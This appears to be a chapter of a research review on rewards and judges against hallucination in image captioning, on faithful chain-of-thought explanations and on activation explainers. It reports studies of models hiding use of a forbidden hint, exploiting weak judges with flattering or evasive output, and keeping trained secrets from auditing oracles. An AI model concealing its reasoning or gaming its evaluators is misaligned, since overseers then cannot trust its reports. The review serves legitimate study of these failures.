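GPT-4 assigned the MMHal-Bench scores from a list of objects and a human answer, without seeing the image. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, found this information too incomplete for detecting hallucinations reliably and had people do the checking. They also changed the human feedback used in training by having annotators rewrite only the false passages in an answer. The original and corrected versions formed a pair that differed only in those passages, so neither length nor style could determine which was preferred.

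They collected 1,400 such pairs. The average answer had 64 words and needed 2.65 corrections. Two-fifths of the corrections concerned objects and a fifth concerned positions. Training used a form of DPO that gave the corrected words five times the weight of the others. On 146 test questions, the share of answers with a hallucination about objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, and the share with a hallucination of any kind fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. About half of the drop in hallucinations of any kind came from additional training on human-labeled questions about images. With that training alone, the share with a hallucination about objects was 34.3%, so the improvement on objects seems to come from the corrections.

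A model trained on just 200 corrections hallucinated about as rarely as one trained on 2,000 whole-answer comparisons from Sun and colleagues' collection. The model trained on corrections also relied less on which objects usually appear in a scene. A newer LLaVA model hallucinated common living-room objects in 25.2% of answers overall, but in 41.8% when the picture showed a living room. For the model trained on corrections, the figures were 5.5% and 8.0%.

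### A judge can have the photograph and not use it

Showing a reward model the image doesn't guarantee that the image affects the score. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three collections of comparisons about images. On new pairs from the collection they were trained on, the models agreed with the recorded choice 91.4% of the time. Removing the images at test time lowered agreement by only 2.8 percentage points.

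In one collection, whose creators had made the worse answers by inserting hallucinations, a reward model that never received images picked the better answer 99.5% of the time. The inserted details were often irrelevant to the question, so the model could detect them from the text alone. Such cues in the wording don't carry over to the other collections, where the ordinary reward models were right only 68.1% of the time. Giving more weight to training pairs that a text-only model gets wrong raised this to 78.5%.

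Newer judges have related problems. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) used a test called *JUPE* on 14 judges that could see the image. They became more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when it came with a plausible explanation. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) had models mark the hallucinated words in long captions. About 85% of the words the best model marked were not hallucinated, and it missed about 84% of the words that were. Invented details that fit the setting, such as a Safari icon in a Mac's dock, were especially hard to find.

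A judge does better with a specific question. Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, first have five vision-language models describe an image. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives the image again with all the descriptions, notes what at least three of them mention and compares this with a caption by the model in training. For everything the caption missed or got wrong, it writes a pass-or-fail test, for instance whether the caption reports the words "24 CARROT CAKE" on a cake. The reward is

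Σ w_m · y_m / Σ w_m

where y_m is 1 if a new caption passes test m and 0 if it fails. The weight w_m is 3 for critical errors such as hallucinations, 2 for important gaps and 1 for matters of polish. A caption that passes one critical and one minor test but fails an important one earns 4/6, or 0.67. Writing the tests for 50,000 images cost about $628, including the descriptions.

The judge that applies the tests is a small language model with no access to the image. When the researchers replaced it with a vision-language model ten times the size, the average score across their measures rose by only 0.28 points. Four general criteria, such as clarity and informativeness, worked much worse than the tests, even though that judge had the image. A model trained on these criteria wrote captions that beat the original model's 55.6% of the time, compared with 67.6% for a model trained on tests written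 for each image. The image helps the judge mainly through the list of things to check. Narrow questions also helped in Yu, Zhang and colleagues' *RLAIF-V* (2024), where an open model's preferences matched people's in 96.7% of pairs when it judged single claims and 66.7% when it judged whole answers.

Rewarding a model based on a judge's answer to a vague question can fail badly. In another comparison, a vision-language judge saw both the image and a reference caption, and rated whole captions from 0 to 10. The smaller captioning models stopped describing pictures and wrote praise instead, such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." The 3-billion-parameter model's captions then beat the original model's only 7.8% of the time, though a 7-billion-parameter model avoided this collapse. A judge that saw the image but no reference caption didn't cause the collapse, so the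 problem wasn't that the judge had too little evidence.

In the human study, annotators chose the captions of the largest RubiCap model in 70% of its comparisons overall and 61% of its comparisons with a model ten times its size. In a blind ranking by GPT-5.4, it also received the lowest hallucination penalty of the five caption sources. Huang and colleagues did not count invented objects with CHAIR, so the evidence on hallucination comes from other models' judgments. The program also writes its tests only once, before training, so they may not cover errors that the captioning model picks up later.

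### Explanations that leave out the forbidden hint

When a chatbot explains its answer, the judge normally sees the question, the explanation and the answer, but not how the model arrived at the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied what preference training does under these conditions in *Truthful or Fabricated?* The explanations in their study are chains of thought, the steps a model writes out before its answer.

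They built two settings in which the prompt contains a useful hint but forbids using it. In Math Book, the model has to solve an algebra problem without consulting the solution printed in the prompt. In BiasQA, it fills in "his" or "her" in a sentence about, say, a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about professions. To measure how much the hint matters, the researchers replace the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word like "person". Before further training, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 74.8% of the problems with the solution available and 56.7% without it, but it acknowledged the solution in only 1.6% of its responses.

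Scores from an off-the-shelf reward model show why training could make this worse. Correct responses scored higher than wrong ones, but admitting to consulting the solution lowered a correct response's score only when the prompt forbade using it. In that case, the highest-scoring policy is to use the solution and leave that out of the explanation.

In a first experiment, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. In Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% while acknowledgments fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But accuracy rose slightly more without the solution, so choosing better mathematics accounts for much of the gain. BiasQA gives clearer evidence. Stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the difference that the profession made grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Acknowledgments rose by only 7 points.

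Their remedy gives the reward model an estimate of what caused the answer, called a causal attribution. For each response, they sample another with the hint removed from the prompt. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response admitting that the model used the solutions, or stereotypes, before the reward model scores it. They add this sentence regardless of what the explanation says, so failing to mention the hint no longer protects the score. A stricter version adds it only if the original answer matched the hint and the new one doesn't.

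They then trained Llama with DPO on the responses that each reward model scored highest and lowest. They called an explanation unfaithful if the model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was there, but the explanation didn't mention the hint.

| Setting and size of reward model | Before further training | Ordinary reward | Sentence added if the answer changed | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
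| Math Book, 8B | 24.8% | 25.7% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| Math Book, 27B | 24.8% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
| BiasQA, 8B | 13.7% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| BiasQA, 27B | 13.7% | 20.8% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

Ordinary preference training increased the share of unfaithful explanations in three of the four rows, though only the last increase is large. The remedy worked well in BiasQA but made little difference in Math Book. When the researchers sampled 16 responses and took the majority answer, the Math Book share rose from 27.2% to about 34% with ordinary training and stayed between 31.6% and 35.2% with the remedy. In a control experiment, adding the sentence to every response had little effect, which suggests that the attribution itself matters.

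The share of unfaithful explanations can fall without the explanations becoming more candid, because the model may simply rely on the hint less. The remedy penalizes reliance whether or not the explanation admits it. In Math Book, no version of the trained model acknowledged the solution in more than about 5% of its responses. In BiasQA with the larger reward model, acknowledgments rose from 25.8% with ordinary training to around 30%. The BiasQA figures are rough, because the model that detected acknowledgments matched human labels only 79% of the time there, compared with 95% in Math Book.

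### A separate reward for admitting it

Another way to remove the incentive to hide something is to stop penalizing admissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to follow its answer with a report on that answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores only the report, for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. In Math Book, one score covered both, so an admission lowered the reward for a good answer. With two scores, a model that has cheated can keep the reward for its answer and earn more by reporting how it produced that answer.

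In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the first has 11 words, and the third, labeled 12, has 20. In its confession, the model reported that the answer did not meet the required counts.

On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. If that is a share of all cases, including those where the model complied, then more than 4.4% of violations went unconfessed. Nearly all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognized its mistake. Confessions also only reveal violations, without preventing them.

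The post describes what the judge scores but not whether the judge also reads the chain of thought. The judge had no labels showing whether the model had really complied. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses in its answers, which scored higher as they got worse. Its confessions became more accurate, however, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one.

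This result counts against the idea that a judge always needs better evidence about the source. But it concerns violations that the model could recognize, some as easy to verify as a word count, and models often can't recognize their own hallucinations. A captioning model that calls a lid a frisbee has probably mistaken the lid for one, and a model that describes an activation as "James" may have no better guess. Separating the rewards would do little to prevent either error, because both resemble the cases that the confessions missed.

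### An attribution is an estimate

The human captions in Sun and colleagues' experiment and the attribution in Ferreira and colleagues' both give the reward model evidence about the source that it couldn't get, or didn't get, from the text it was scoring. The two kinds of evidence differ in how far they can be trusted. Five captions may all leave out a frisbee, but anyone who doubts them can look at the photograph. The attribution comes from comparing two responses, and it can be wrong in both directions.

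If a model ignores the profession in BiasQA and picks between the two pronouns at random, its two answers will differ half the time. Each time they differ, the reward model will receive a false statement that the answer relied on stereotypes. The stricter version also requires the first answer to be the stereotyped one, which halves the false alarms to a quarter of all cases. This may be why it did better when the researchers used it to choose among 16 responses. With the larger reward model, it removed 41% of the hint's effect in Math Book and 71% in BiasQA, compared with 9% and 32% for the simpler version. However, researchers can use the stricter version only if they know in advance which answer the hint favors.

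The opposite error occurs when a model copies the solution to a problem that it could have solved anyway. Its answer stays the same when the solution is removed, so the attribution shows no influence. Sampling more responses would reduce the false alarms, but it wouldn't detect this kind of copying. The method also can only test hints that somebody has thought to remove, and Ferreira and colleagues knew where the hint was because they had put it there.

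An attribution also contains much less information than a photograph. An annotator who reads "frisbee" can look at the picture and write "lid", which made the corrections in *RLHF-V* so efficient. A changed answer in Math Book suggests that the solution mattered, but the judge can't tell from it whether the model copied the solution, checked its own work against it or used it to choose between two guesses. The judge can therefore mark the explanation down, but nobody has enough information to write the correct one.

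## Rewarding claims that have been checked one by one

The judge in *RubiCap* did better with a list of narrow questions than with a general rating. Several groups have gone further by basing the reward on a separate check of each object or claim in a text. In captioning, such rewards greatly reduced hallucination, but only the ones that also counted omissions kept the captions complete. Similar checks made explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) more accurate about the text the target model was reading, but these checks can't test claims about the model's own processing.

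### A reward for saying less

The simplest check compares a caption with a list of the objects in the image. CHAIR already counts the mentioned objects that aren't there, so a researcher can use 1 − CHAIR_i, the caption's precision, as a reward. But precision doesn't measure recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. A model rewarded for precision alone can score very well by naming only the two or three objects that are hardest to get wrong.

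Suppose an image contains ten objects. One caption names ten objects and gets two wrong, another names only three and gets them all right, and a third lists twenty things that are often found in such a scene, including all ten that are there. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2 · correct / (named + present)

| Caption | Named | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
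|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with two errors | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Short and safe | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| Everything likely | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

Precision ranks the short caption first, even though that caption leaves out most of the image, and recall ranks the indiscriminate list first. F1 ranks the detailed caption above both.

F1 still rewards some guessing. Adding another object raises expected precision only if its chance of being right is higher than the caption's current precision, which is 80% for the detailed caption. It raises expected F1 if that chance is higher than half the current F1 score, which is 40% here. That threshold is slightly lower than the 46% in the CIDEr example, but F1 here is measured against the contents of the image rather than what five people happened to mention.

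In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tried both rewards on InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained little more than twenty vectors placed before the instruction. The object lists came from the human labels in MSCOCO.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Captions with an invented object |
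|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| Precision only (1 − CHAIR_i) | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| F1 | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

With the precision reward, the model stopped mentioning most of what it had previously described correctly. With the F1 reward, it mentioned almost as many real objects as before, and its precision was only half a point lower than with the precision reward. Most of the objects InstructBLIP made up were probably poor guesses, with a chance of being right well below the roughly 40% at which F1 starts to reward mentioning them.

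Nguyen and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 41%", meaning percentage points. In their main comparison, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, a relative reduction of 70%. On Visual Genome, a dataset whose images have more labeled objects, the share fell from 72% to 43%. The average caption shrank from 110 tokens to 81, but recall stayed nearly constant, which suggests that the cuts removed mainly invented content and padding. The method also worked with an object detector in place of the human labels, though somewhat less well, with invented objects in 22.3% of captions. All of these figures come from single training runs.

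The check covers only which kinds of object a caption names. For one photograph, the original model described a pair of zebras playfully fighting, while the trained model described several zebras, some standing on top of each other and others running around the field. The two descriptions are unlikely to both be right, but both mention zebras, and nothing else about the zebras affects the score.

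### Checking more than objects

CHAIR can miss even a wrong object because its vocabulary is fixed. *MOCHa* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a child playing the drums with the caption "A man playing the guitar". CHAIR detects no error, because its synonym list groups "man" with "child" and its 80 object types don't include guitars.

Their own reward has three parts. A language model trained to recognize contradictions estimates the probability p that the caption contradicts a reference caption. BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, compares the caption with the references. A KL penalty keeps the captioning model close to its earlier self. The total is

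α · (1 − 2p) + (1 − α) · BERTScore − β · log( p_new / p_old )

with α set to 0.5. This checks the caption as a whole and not claim by claim, but it separates being wrong from being uninformative, and Ben-Kish and colleagues tested what happens without each part. The model in the table is BLIP-Large, which writes short captions and rarely invents objects to begin with.

| Reward | CIDEr | Captions with an invented object |
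|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 138.4 | 3.5% |
| All three parts | 139.6 | 3.1% |
| Without the contradiction check | 142.3 | 4.4% |
| Without BERTScore | 132.9 | 2.3% |

Without the contradiction check, the reward measured only resemblance to human captions, and hallucination rose, as it often did in CIDEr training. Without BERTScore, the model said less in a different way. It described a vintage car in a field as "Spectators could enjoy the old fashions of the fifties". No reference caption contradicts that sentence, because it says almost nothing that could be wrong.

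The full reward improved both columns only slightly. One reason may be that the program does not use the image. If all five reference captions omit what is lying on the sand, a caption that invents a frisbee there contradicts none of them.

*SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a caption and then revise it. A parser breaks both versions and a reference caption into objects, attributes such as color, and relations such as "on top of". The reward goes up for each correct addition or removal. For objects and attributes, it also goes down for wrong additions and removals. The reward depends heavily on the reference, so people corrected 6,500 captions written by GPT-4o, deleting errors and adding objects until each caption covered at least 80% of the objects in the image.

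The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B first by imitation and then with this reward, and tested the revised captions on 500 photographs. Imitation alone gave an object precision of 80.5% and a recall of 62.2%. Rewarding correct changes without penalizing wrong ones raised recall to 67.6% but lowered precision to 77.5%. Adding the penalties restored almost all of the lost precision, bringing it to 80.2%, and reduced recall only to 66.0%. Training on the change in one overall score, which also combined objects, attributes and relations, gave about the same precision but a recall of only 64.4%.

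These gains are relative to the imitation-trained model. Before any of this training, Qwen2-VL-7B had a precision of about 84% and a recall of about 56%. The final captions are much more complete than the original model's but slightly less accurate.

### One overall score against a list of errors

A single score can reflect both errors and omissions if a judge looks at the image and weighs one against the other. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tested this on long captions by Qwen3-VL-32B, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. In the simple version, the judge scored each caption from 0 to 10. Its instructions listed coverage among the criteria but set a heavier penalty for hallucination than for omission.

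Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and missed more facts. The effect was strongest when the judge had no reference caption for comparison. On a separate test of captioning ability, the average score of the model trained with that judge fell from 69.5 to 65.8, and its score for object counts fell from 44.1 to 31.1. The reward during training was high because short, cautious captions easily scored well.

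The alternative has the judge list the differences between the caption and a reference caption, check each one against the image, and record what each caption got wrong or left out. The reference only suggests what to look at. If it is wrong and the new caption is right, the new caption loses nothing. In one version the reward is

1 − E / (W · D)

where D is the number of differences, E the total weight of the new caption's errors and W the largest weight. A false statement normally has a weight of 1.6, an omission 1.25 and a fault of style 1. If the judge finds five differences, with one false statement and one omission in the new caption, the reward is 1 − 2.85/8, or 0.64. A second version also subtracts the errors in the reference, so a caption can gain by beating it. That version raised the average on the captioning test from 69.5 to 71.5.

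Changing the weights shifts the balance between the two kinds of error. The table shows the second version.

| Weights (style, omission, false statement) | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

A small calculation explains the direction of the trend. Suppose the model sees something red on the beach and isn't sure it's a lid. The penalty for leaving it out is 1.25. The penalty for naming it is 1.6 if the name is wrong and zero if it's right, so a guess with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of (1 − p) · 1.6, which is less than 1.25 whenever p is above 22%. With the weights in the last row the threshold is 25%, and with equal weights the expected penalty for guessing is never higher than the penalty for leaving the object out. Checking every claim therefore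 doesn't stop a model from guessing. How much it guesses depends on how large a penalty someone chooses for a false claim relative to a missing one.

The model could also try to avoid choosing by writing "a lid or a frisbee". The judge counts this as an error if the image is clear, and the program cuts the reward by about 10% for every hedge beyond one per 90 words. Without that penalty, hedges were about twice as common.

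Three experts reviewed roughly 300 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 87% of them. However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training references, judged the captions in training and counted the errors in the table, so anything it tends to miss would affect all three. GPT-5.2's counts for the same captions correlated only moderately with Gemini's for hallucinations (0.54) and less for missing facts (0.33). Omissions seem harder to judge, which is a problem for any reward that has to account for them.

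### Down to single words

Most of these methods still combine their checks into one score for the whole caption. *TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces a reward model that marks each token as good or bad. To get training data, the researchers had a language model change one detail in a correct caption, such as turning a dog chasing a ball into a cat chasing a ball. The changed words can then be marked as bad without hand labeling.

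The reward model labels about 99% of tokens correctly, but more than 95% of the tokens are good, so a model that labeled every token good would also score above 95%. Its token labels are still useful for correcting captions. People who corrected machine-written captions took 33 seconds per caption with the labels and 111 seconds with only a verdict on the whole caption. GPT-4V improved 12 of 25 flagged captions and made 2 worse when it received the labels. It improved 2 and made 2 worse when it was told only that the caption contained an error.

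Fu and colleagues did not train a captioning model on these word-level rewards, leaving that for later work. *BALTO* (2026) describes token-level rewards aimed specifically at hallucination as still underexplored. RLHF-V's corrections and the word-level penalties in Kim and colleagues' redrawing reward both got good results, which suggests that such rewards would help. But so far the evidence for checking claims is much stronger than the evidence for rewarding words separately.

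### Checking an autoencoder's names and numbers

An NLA's explanation also consists of separate claims, and many of them concern the text that the target model was reading, so anyone with that text can check them. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* uses a simple program that picks out specific details in an explanation, such as names and numbers, and searches for each in the source text. If the explanation mentions "Jake" and "17" but only "Jake" occurs in the text, the score is 0.5. The author added this score to the reconstruction reward and trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B for another 800 steps.

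| Further training steps | Share of details found in the text | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.4126 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.4172 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.4194 |

The share more than tripled while reconstruction stayed about the same. This fits the earlier calculation with "Mike" and "James". A correct name helps the reconstructor at least as much as a wrong one, so the two parts of the reward don't conflict.

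The new score is a form of precision and has the same loophole as CHAIR: an explanation whose only detail is one correct name gets a perfect score. The post doesn't report how many details each explanation contains, so part of the rise could come from naming fewer things. The stable FVE is some evidence against that, because the swapping test had shown that reconstruction depends heavily on names and numbers.

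An exact search also makes mistakes. It rejects a correct name that is spelled differently, and it accepts "Bob lent Alice a book" when Alice lent the book to Bob, because both names are in the text. A verbalizer can also pass the search by copying. After all 800 steps, more than half of the details still failed the search.

A grounding score can rise without the explanations improving. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), rewarding a verbalizer for grounding changed which of its sentences the metric counted but didn't make its explanations better grounded. This could happen with any score that measures the share of checkable claims that are true. If the verbalizer replaces the false claim "James is alive" with "a personal statement about survival", which is too vague to check, the share goes up even though the explanation contains no new true claim.

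### A judge in place of a search

Bazzani and Mossing used a judge that can read for meaning. Claude Opus 4.8 receives the source text up to the point of the activation, four sampled continuations of it and a group of explanations in random order. It checks claims about the text against the text, and claims about what comes next against the continuations. Each explanation gets a score s from 1 to 9, which changes its reward by

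β · (s − 5) / 4

where β is set so that this term accounts for roughly half of the variation in reward. A score of 5 changes nothing. Specific, correct claims raise the score, false ones lower it sharply, and statements that are true of almost any text earn next to nothing.

The researchers first tried penalizing false claims throughout training. False claims became rarer, but mostly because the explanations contained less information. For example, one source text was an announcement from a Korean language program that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's explanation mentioned a student organization at UC Berkeley and a Korean club at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event in a "likely university setting involving students or program involvement".

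This is the same retreat that overall scores caused in captioning, except that the model hedges and generalizes instead of writing less. The caution can help, since an auditor is better off with "likely university setting" than with the wrong university. But it is hard to tell whether the caution was justified. In *ClaimDiff-RL* the judge can look at the photograph and see that the object is plainly a lid, whereas nobody can look at the activation and see whether it contained information about Cornell specifically or only about some university.

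Their solution was to train normally for 500 rounds, then add the judge for 50 more. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. Vagueness, as rated by Claude Opus 4.8, rose from 3.2 to 3.6, so a little of the problem remained. Scores held up on most other tests, including those for secret words and the methods behind math answers.

Claim-level checks therefore work for NLAs as they do for captions, and they also need to be balanced by a measure of completeness. For captions, that measure was recall. Recall can't be calculated for an NLA's explanation because there is no list of everything an activation contains. The reconstruction reward has to take its place, since an activation is harder to rebuild from an explanation that leaves out too much. The vague explanations produced when the judge's penalty applied throughout training show that the reconstruction reward was too weak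 to balance it.

### True of the text or true of the activation

The checks cover only the text and its continuations. Under Bazzani and Mossing's instructions to the judge, claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing". The reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. But an explanation has room for only about 150 tokens, and every sentence about the text can earn some reward. Long training on such a reward might fill that space with facts that an auditor could have learned by reading the text.

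Adding the reconstruction reward doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes the model's processing. The LessWrong post mentions an experiment in which a language model wrote a description after seeing only the text, never the activation. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation from this description about as well as from a real verbalizer's. Such a description could also pass every factual check, so both parts of the reward can favor a good summary of the text.

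Another objection is that this kind of supervision may pull explanations away from what the activation holds, because the text and the activation can disagree. If the target model has confused Mike with James, an explanation that mentions James is faithful, but the fact-check penalizes it. If the activation has lost the name altogether, the reward encourages the verbalizer to infer a likely name from whatever else is there. This conflict doesn't arise in captioning, because the checker consults the same photograph that the caption describes.

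After the 50 supervised rounds, the NLA in Bazzani and Mossing's study was less likely to report a concept that the researchers had added to the model's activations, which fits this worry. A judge that reads only the text would mark such a concept as invented, because it is in the activations but not in the text. The researchers don't establish that this caused the drop. The score for secret words, which are also missing from the text, didn't change, and that counts somewhat against this explanation.

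The alternative reward in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* avoids the conflict because it is based on the activation rather than the text, so it would not penalize a faithful report of a misreading. But that reward only curbed the growth of confabulation, and it does not identify which unsupported claims, if any, faithfully report what the model misread.

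## Using experiments on the model as the answer key

To test whether a hint in a prompt influenced a model's answer, a researcher can delete the hint and run the model again. Reading the prompt alone doesn't reveal this. The result can serve as a label for training or testing explanations, and getting it doesn't require interpreting activations. Training on such labels has made models much better at answering narrow questions about themselves. In tests based on these labels, tools that read activations have so far not helped predict how a model's ordinary behavior will respond to a changed prompt.

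### Planting a known state

The simplest state to plant is an instruction, such as LatentQA's instruction to talk like a pirate, because the label follows from it. One difficulty with the method, according to Barez and colleagues, is that what the second model learns may not generalize.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues tried to get broader skills from more varied questions. To the planted instructions they added seven classification tasks, such as deciding whether a movie review is positive, and a task for which any text supplies the answers. The oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after it. The full mix has about a million examples. At each placeholder in its prompt, the oracle combines an activation v from the target with its own activation h:

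h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The target contributes only a direction, rescaled to the length of the oracle's own activation.

They tested the oracles on secrets that other researchers had trained into models. In one set of 20 models, each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracles had never received activations from a fine-tuned model during training, so they had learned something more general than their training tasks. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, however, methods that only prompt the model worked better.

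An oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if an auditor could tell which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, studied this with four oracles that named the secret word in 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle how confident it was gave no useful signal. In two samples from a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. A better method was to ask the same question twenty times and count how often the most common answer came up, which gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Having the oracle choose from a list of 20 candidate words worked best and more than doubled accuracy for some oracles, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such list.

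Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will audit made it worse at naming that model's secret word. They used models trained only on the Taboo game, which probably made the secrets easier to read. An ordinary oracle named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The word was still recoverable from the oracle's own activations, so the failure came between reading the word and reporting it. For models that refused to give hints, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

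A likely reason is that the secret was in the activations throughout the oracle's training, but the labels were all about other things. The oracle could then learn to leave the secret out, even if every label was true. A captioning model would likewise learn to leave out a watermark if every training photograph had one and no reference caption mentioned it.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences that take numbers to describe. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of choice, so that Macbeth always picks between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each character has five random weights between −100 and 100. The character chooses the option with the higher total

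Σ ω_i · o_i

where o_i is the option's value on attribute i and ω_i the weight of that attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The weights never appeared in the training data, and common sense was no help, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then had GPT-4o report how heavily it weighed each attribute. Its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that its choices implied, compared with 0.10 for the original GPT-4o. Next they trained the model to imitate correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, which raised the correlation to 0.74. GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.50 to 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences that the models had without any fine-tuning. The training labels were slightly off because they were the weights that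 the researchers had aimed for, which had a correlation of 0.84 with those implied by GPT-4o's choices. The researchers used imitation rather than reward training, but a reward could be computed from the same numbers.

Planting a state doesn't always require fine-tuning the target. In Bazzani and Mossing's test, adding a concept directly to the activations was enough.

### Interfering with a computation

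In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues took their labels from existing methods for studying a model's internals, rather than planting anything in the model. They trained explainer models to answer three types of question.

**What does a feature respond to?** A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation down into a few directions from a large catalog, and researchers call each direction a feature. A feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" should get the description "city names". To score a description E, another language model uses it to predict how active the feature will be at each word of a text. The score is the correlation

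corr( a_v , â_E )

between the real activity a_v and the predicted activity â_E.

**What happens if an activation changes?** The target model would continue "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers use activation patching to replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", then record whether the continuation changes, and to what.

To see how the model answers without part of the input, the researchers delete a note such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question and record the new answer.

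For all three, the explainer minimizes the same imitation loss as a captioning model,

−E_q [ log p( T(M, q) | q ) ]

where q is a question about the target model M, T(M, q) is the answer that the method gives, p is the explainer's probability for that answer, and E_q is the average over questions.

For the question about features, the target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the labels came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature descriptions that language models had written. The table gives scores out of 100. A judge model compared each description with the label, and the correlation score measured how well the description predicted the feature's activity. The last column gives scores on whole activations, which the explainers hadn't trained on.

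| Explainer | Judge, new features | Correlation, new features | Correlation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbor | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
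| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The nearest-neighbor method copies the label of the most similar feature in the training data, so the difference between 58.5 and 76.2 is evidence that the explainer learned to do more than look up labels. But on whole activations, training raised Llama's score only from 43.3 to 49.7.

The table only partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that models are best at explaining themselves, because two models closely related to the target did about as well as the target on new features. An explainer's performance seems to depend on how similar its activations are to the target's. The 70-billion-parameter Llama needs a translator between its activations and the target's. Its score from the judge was 63.9 when the translator started from random values and 74.1 when the researchers had first trained the translator to align the two sets of activations.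 The smaller Llama may therefore have an advantage mainly because the activations are already in a form it can use. It also learned from much less data than Qwen. With 0.8% of the training features, the smaller Llama reached 71% of its final score from the judge, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

The Neuronpedia labels, which Li and colleagues call "gold", are imperfect. Llama's descriptions predicted activity slightly better than the labels it had trained on, 45.1 against 43.3. This can happen if the errors in the labels are fairly random, because the model then learns mainly what the labels have in common. Li and colleagues also examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. Only about a quarter were clear errors by the explainer. In 43.5% the label was wrong or vague, in 11% the judge was mistaken, and the rest concerned features that are active too rarely to describe well.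 In one case of a wrong label, the feature responds to phrases like "rather than", but the label mentions technical terms about computation. The explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. These were the worst-scoring cases, so the labels are probably better in general.

Labels from swapping activations or deleting input don't have this problem, since they record what the model did. After training on questions about itself, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of a swap 64% of the time and of deleting a hint 83% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same questions about Qwen, was right 54% and 58% of the time. Without training, Qwen was right 5% and 9% of the time. It predicted in only 8.6% of cases that deleting the hint would change its answer, although its answer changed in about half of them.

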